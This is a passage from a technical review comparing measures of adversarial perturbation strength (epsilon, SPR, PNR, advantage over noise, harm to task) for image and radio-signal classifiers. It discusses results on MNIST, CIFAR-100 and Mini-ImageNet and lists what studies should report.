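On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to 0% with perturbations that had an RMS of 0.063. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 left 51% of the images correctly classified, although people could hardly read them. They do not name the network used in the noise test. If both figures apply to similar networks, the attack's advantage over noise is at least 20 log₁₀(1.0 / 0.063) = 24 dB, since the noise would have to be even stronger to do the same damage.

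Weaker noise in their tests also caused far fewer errors than the attacks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, about the size of the attacks, raised the error rates of three networks on test images from about 2% to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while the attacks raised them to 100%. In another experiment, two networks that made no mistakes on clean training images had error rates of 5% and 4.3% with noise of standard deviation 0.3. That noise had 13 to 14 dB more power than the attacks that caused errors on every image.

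By these figures, designing the perturbation gains at least 16 dB more on MNIST than on the radio signals. The linear calculation predicts a difference of only 5 dB (29 dB for MNIST and 24 dB for the radio signals), so the number of inputs explains less than a third of the observed difference. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in how the two groups measured.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation for each image, while Flowers and colleagues took a single sign step (FGSM) with the same perturbation power for every signal. The network would have misclassified many of those signals at a lower perturbation power, so 8 dB understates what a better attack could achieve. FGSM also moves in a straight line from the original signal, and at an SPR of 10 dB the network's response may no longer be close to linear.

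The choice of threshold matters as much. For a linear classifier with 256 inputs, noise needs 17 dB more power than the smallest attack to flip the answer 1% of the time, 24 dB more to flip it 16% of the time, and 30 dB more to flip it 30% of the time. Noise that is equally likely to push in either direction never flips the answer more than half the time, so the attack's advantage is infinite for any threshold above 50%. Neither experiment used a two-class linear model, but the same problem arises whenever noise cannot reach the error rate that an attack can.

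Clipping affects the MNIST figure in particular. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 takes most pixels of a digit far outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping the noisy values to that range would reduce the RMS change in a black or white pixel to 0.51, and the advantage would fall by 6 dB, to 18 dB. Clipping did not weaken the attack, because Szegedy and colleagues kept it within the valid range during the search.

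Matching these conditions would make the number more reliable, but it would still not measure vulnerability. Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels raises the advantage, although the attack is no stronger. The number is better suited to the narrower purpose of separating the effect of an attack's design from that of its power, which is why Sadeghi and Larsson compared their attacks with jamming.

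### What each measure makes comparable

Six measures have come up as candidates for comparing attacks. Each works within certain limits.

| Measure | What it makes comparable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ε | attacks on the same data at the same scale | the strength of the input |
| SPR | relative power in any domain | noise, input size and the difficulty of the task |
| PNR | perturbations at receivers with known noise | the strength of the signal |
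| Advantage over noise | the benefit of design over raw power | whether the classifier is vulnerable at a realistic power |
| Distance to a true label change | how far a mistake is from being excusable | the attacker's practical limits |
| Harm to the task | attacks on the same service | the size of the perturbation |

SPR is the only one of the six measures that is easy to calculate for photographs, radio, audio and body signals alike. A statement such as "this radio perturbation has 32 dB more relative power than that image perturbation" is valid if both figures treat the mean in a stated way. It doesn't show that the radio classifier is 32 dB more robust, because the classifiers have different tasks and the attacks had different success criteria. PNR is also harder to use outside radio, since an image file does not come with a known noise level.

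The distance to a true label change is arguably the best measure for judging a classifier, because it accounts for how difficult the task is. The classifier failed on the 16-QAM signal at an SPR of just under 30 dB, while turning 16-QAM halfway into 64-QAM takes an SPR of about 20 dB. The attack therefore had about a tenth of the power needed to make the correct answer ambiguous, so the mistake was the classifier's fault.

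The MNIST attack's RMS of 0.063 is an L_2 norm of 1.8, slightly more than half the distance of 3.21 that Goodfellow found between one 7 and one 9. For that pair, a perturbation of this size could reach the midpoint between the two digits. Most pairs are probably further apart, and noise-like changes of this size leave digits readable, so the network's misclassifications still count as failures. But an L_2 norm that sounds small can be large for the task.

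Few other tasks allow such a calculation. It works for the modulation schemes because their symbol positions are known, but there is no known formula for the smallest edit that makes a panda look like a gibbon to people. Researchers would have to ask people to judge many edited photographs, and the answer would depend on which edits the researchers tried.

Measuring attack strength by harm to the task avoids the need to compare perturbation sizes. Such a measure can rank two attacks that raise the bit error rate on the same link, or two that change diagnoses from the same heart recordings, but it cannot rank an attack on the link against one on the diagnoses. Comparing them would require judging how much each kind of failure matters, which cannot be determined from any property of the perturbation.

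### What a study should report

No single measure covers everything, so a study has to report enough for readers to calculate the one they need. The differences between the panda and the radio signal, together with the problems in the noise comparison, lead to the following list:

- The input scale, the number of real values n, and the average power of the inputs with and without the mean. These allow conversion between ε, L_2 norm and SPR.
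- The measured L_2 and L_∞ norms of the perturbations after clipping, as well as the nominal budget.
- For signals with noise, the SNR, whether "signal power" includes the noise, and where the power was measured.
- The attack, its number of steps, and whether it had a fixed budget or searched for the smallest perturbation.
- Accuracy without an attack and over a range of budgets, so that readers can compare studies at the same error rate.
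- Accuracy under random noise of the same measured power, clipped in the same way.
- An estimate of the perturbation that would change the correct answer, or a measure of harm to the task, if either is available.

Ismalej and colleagues meet several of these requirements in their study of MNIST networks. They state the pixel range, the 784 inputs, the attack formulas and the accuracy at five budgets, and they measure the perturbations after clipping. The nominal budget alone is not enough, because it can overstate the size of the perturbation. At an ε of 8/255, FGSM should produce an L_2 norm of 0.88, but the average was 0.67 because many pixels were already at the limit of their range.

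The FGSM and L_∞ attacks on an undefended network also rank differently when compared by measured norm instead of at equal ε. The table compares them at equal ε and also includes the L_∞ attack at its largest budget, where its average L_2 norm is close to that of FGSM at 8/255.

| Attack | ε | Average L_2 norm | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.67 | 23.2 |
| L_∞ attack | 8/255 | 0.16 | 5.5 |
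| L_∞ attack | 32/255 | 0.64 | 38.0 |

At nearly equal energy, the L_∞ attack did more damage than FGSM, as the linear calculation predicts for a perturbation proportional to the gradient. This comparison assumes that the average norms apply to the undefended network. Ismalej and colleagues do not compare these attacks with random noise, so their results do not show how much of the damage comes from power alone.

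Liu and colleagues, who proposed the SDM attack, give the budget, step size and number of steps for their main experiments and test six budgets under each norm. Their main results tables list only nominal budgets, and the same budgets apply to datasets with different image sizes, so the L_2 results are hard to compare across datasets. Images in Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are commonly 84 by 84 pixels. If Liu and colleagues used that size, each image has about seven times as many values as a CIFAR-100 image, so the same L_2 norm allows about 8 dB less power per value.

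The success rates they report against a ResNet-34 network after ordinary PGD training fit this prediction. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack | L_∞ 8/255, CIFAR-100 | L_∞ 8/255, Mini-ImageNet | L_2 1.0, CIFAR-100 | L_2 1.0, Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77.2% | 78.3% | 81.8% | 75.5% |
| APGD | 78.2% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| SDM | 80.6% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 80.2% |

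The Mini-ImageNet network seems slightly easier to fool than the CIFAR-100 network under L_∞ but harder to fool under L_2, so a reader who saw only one norm would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Image size may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in content. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable, because every attack in a column had the same budget and the same images.

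Of the recent radio studies described earlier, the one by Zhai and colleagues meets the requirements on power and random noise, while the one by Owfi and colleagues gives no perturbation size.
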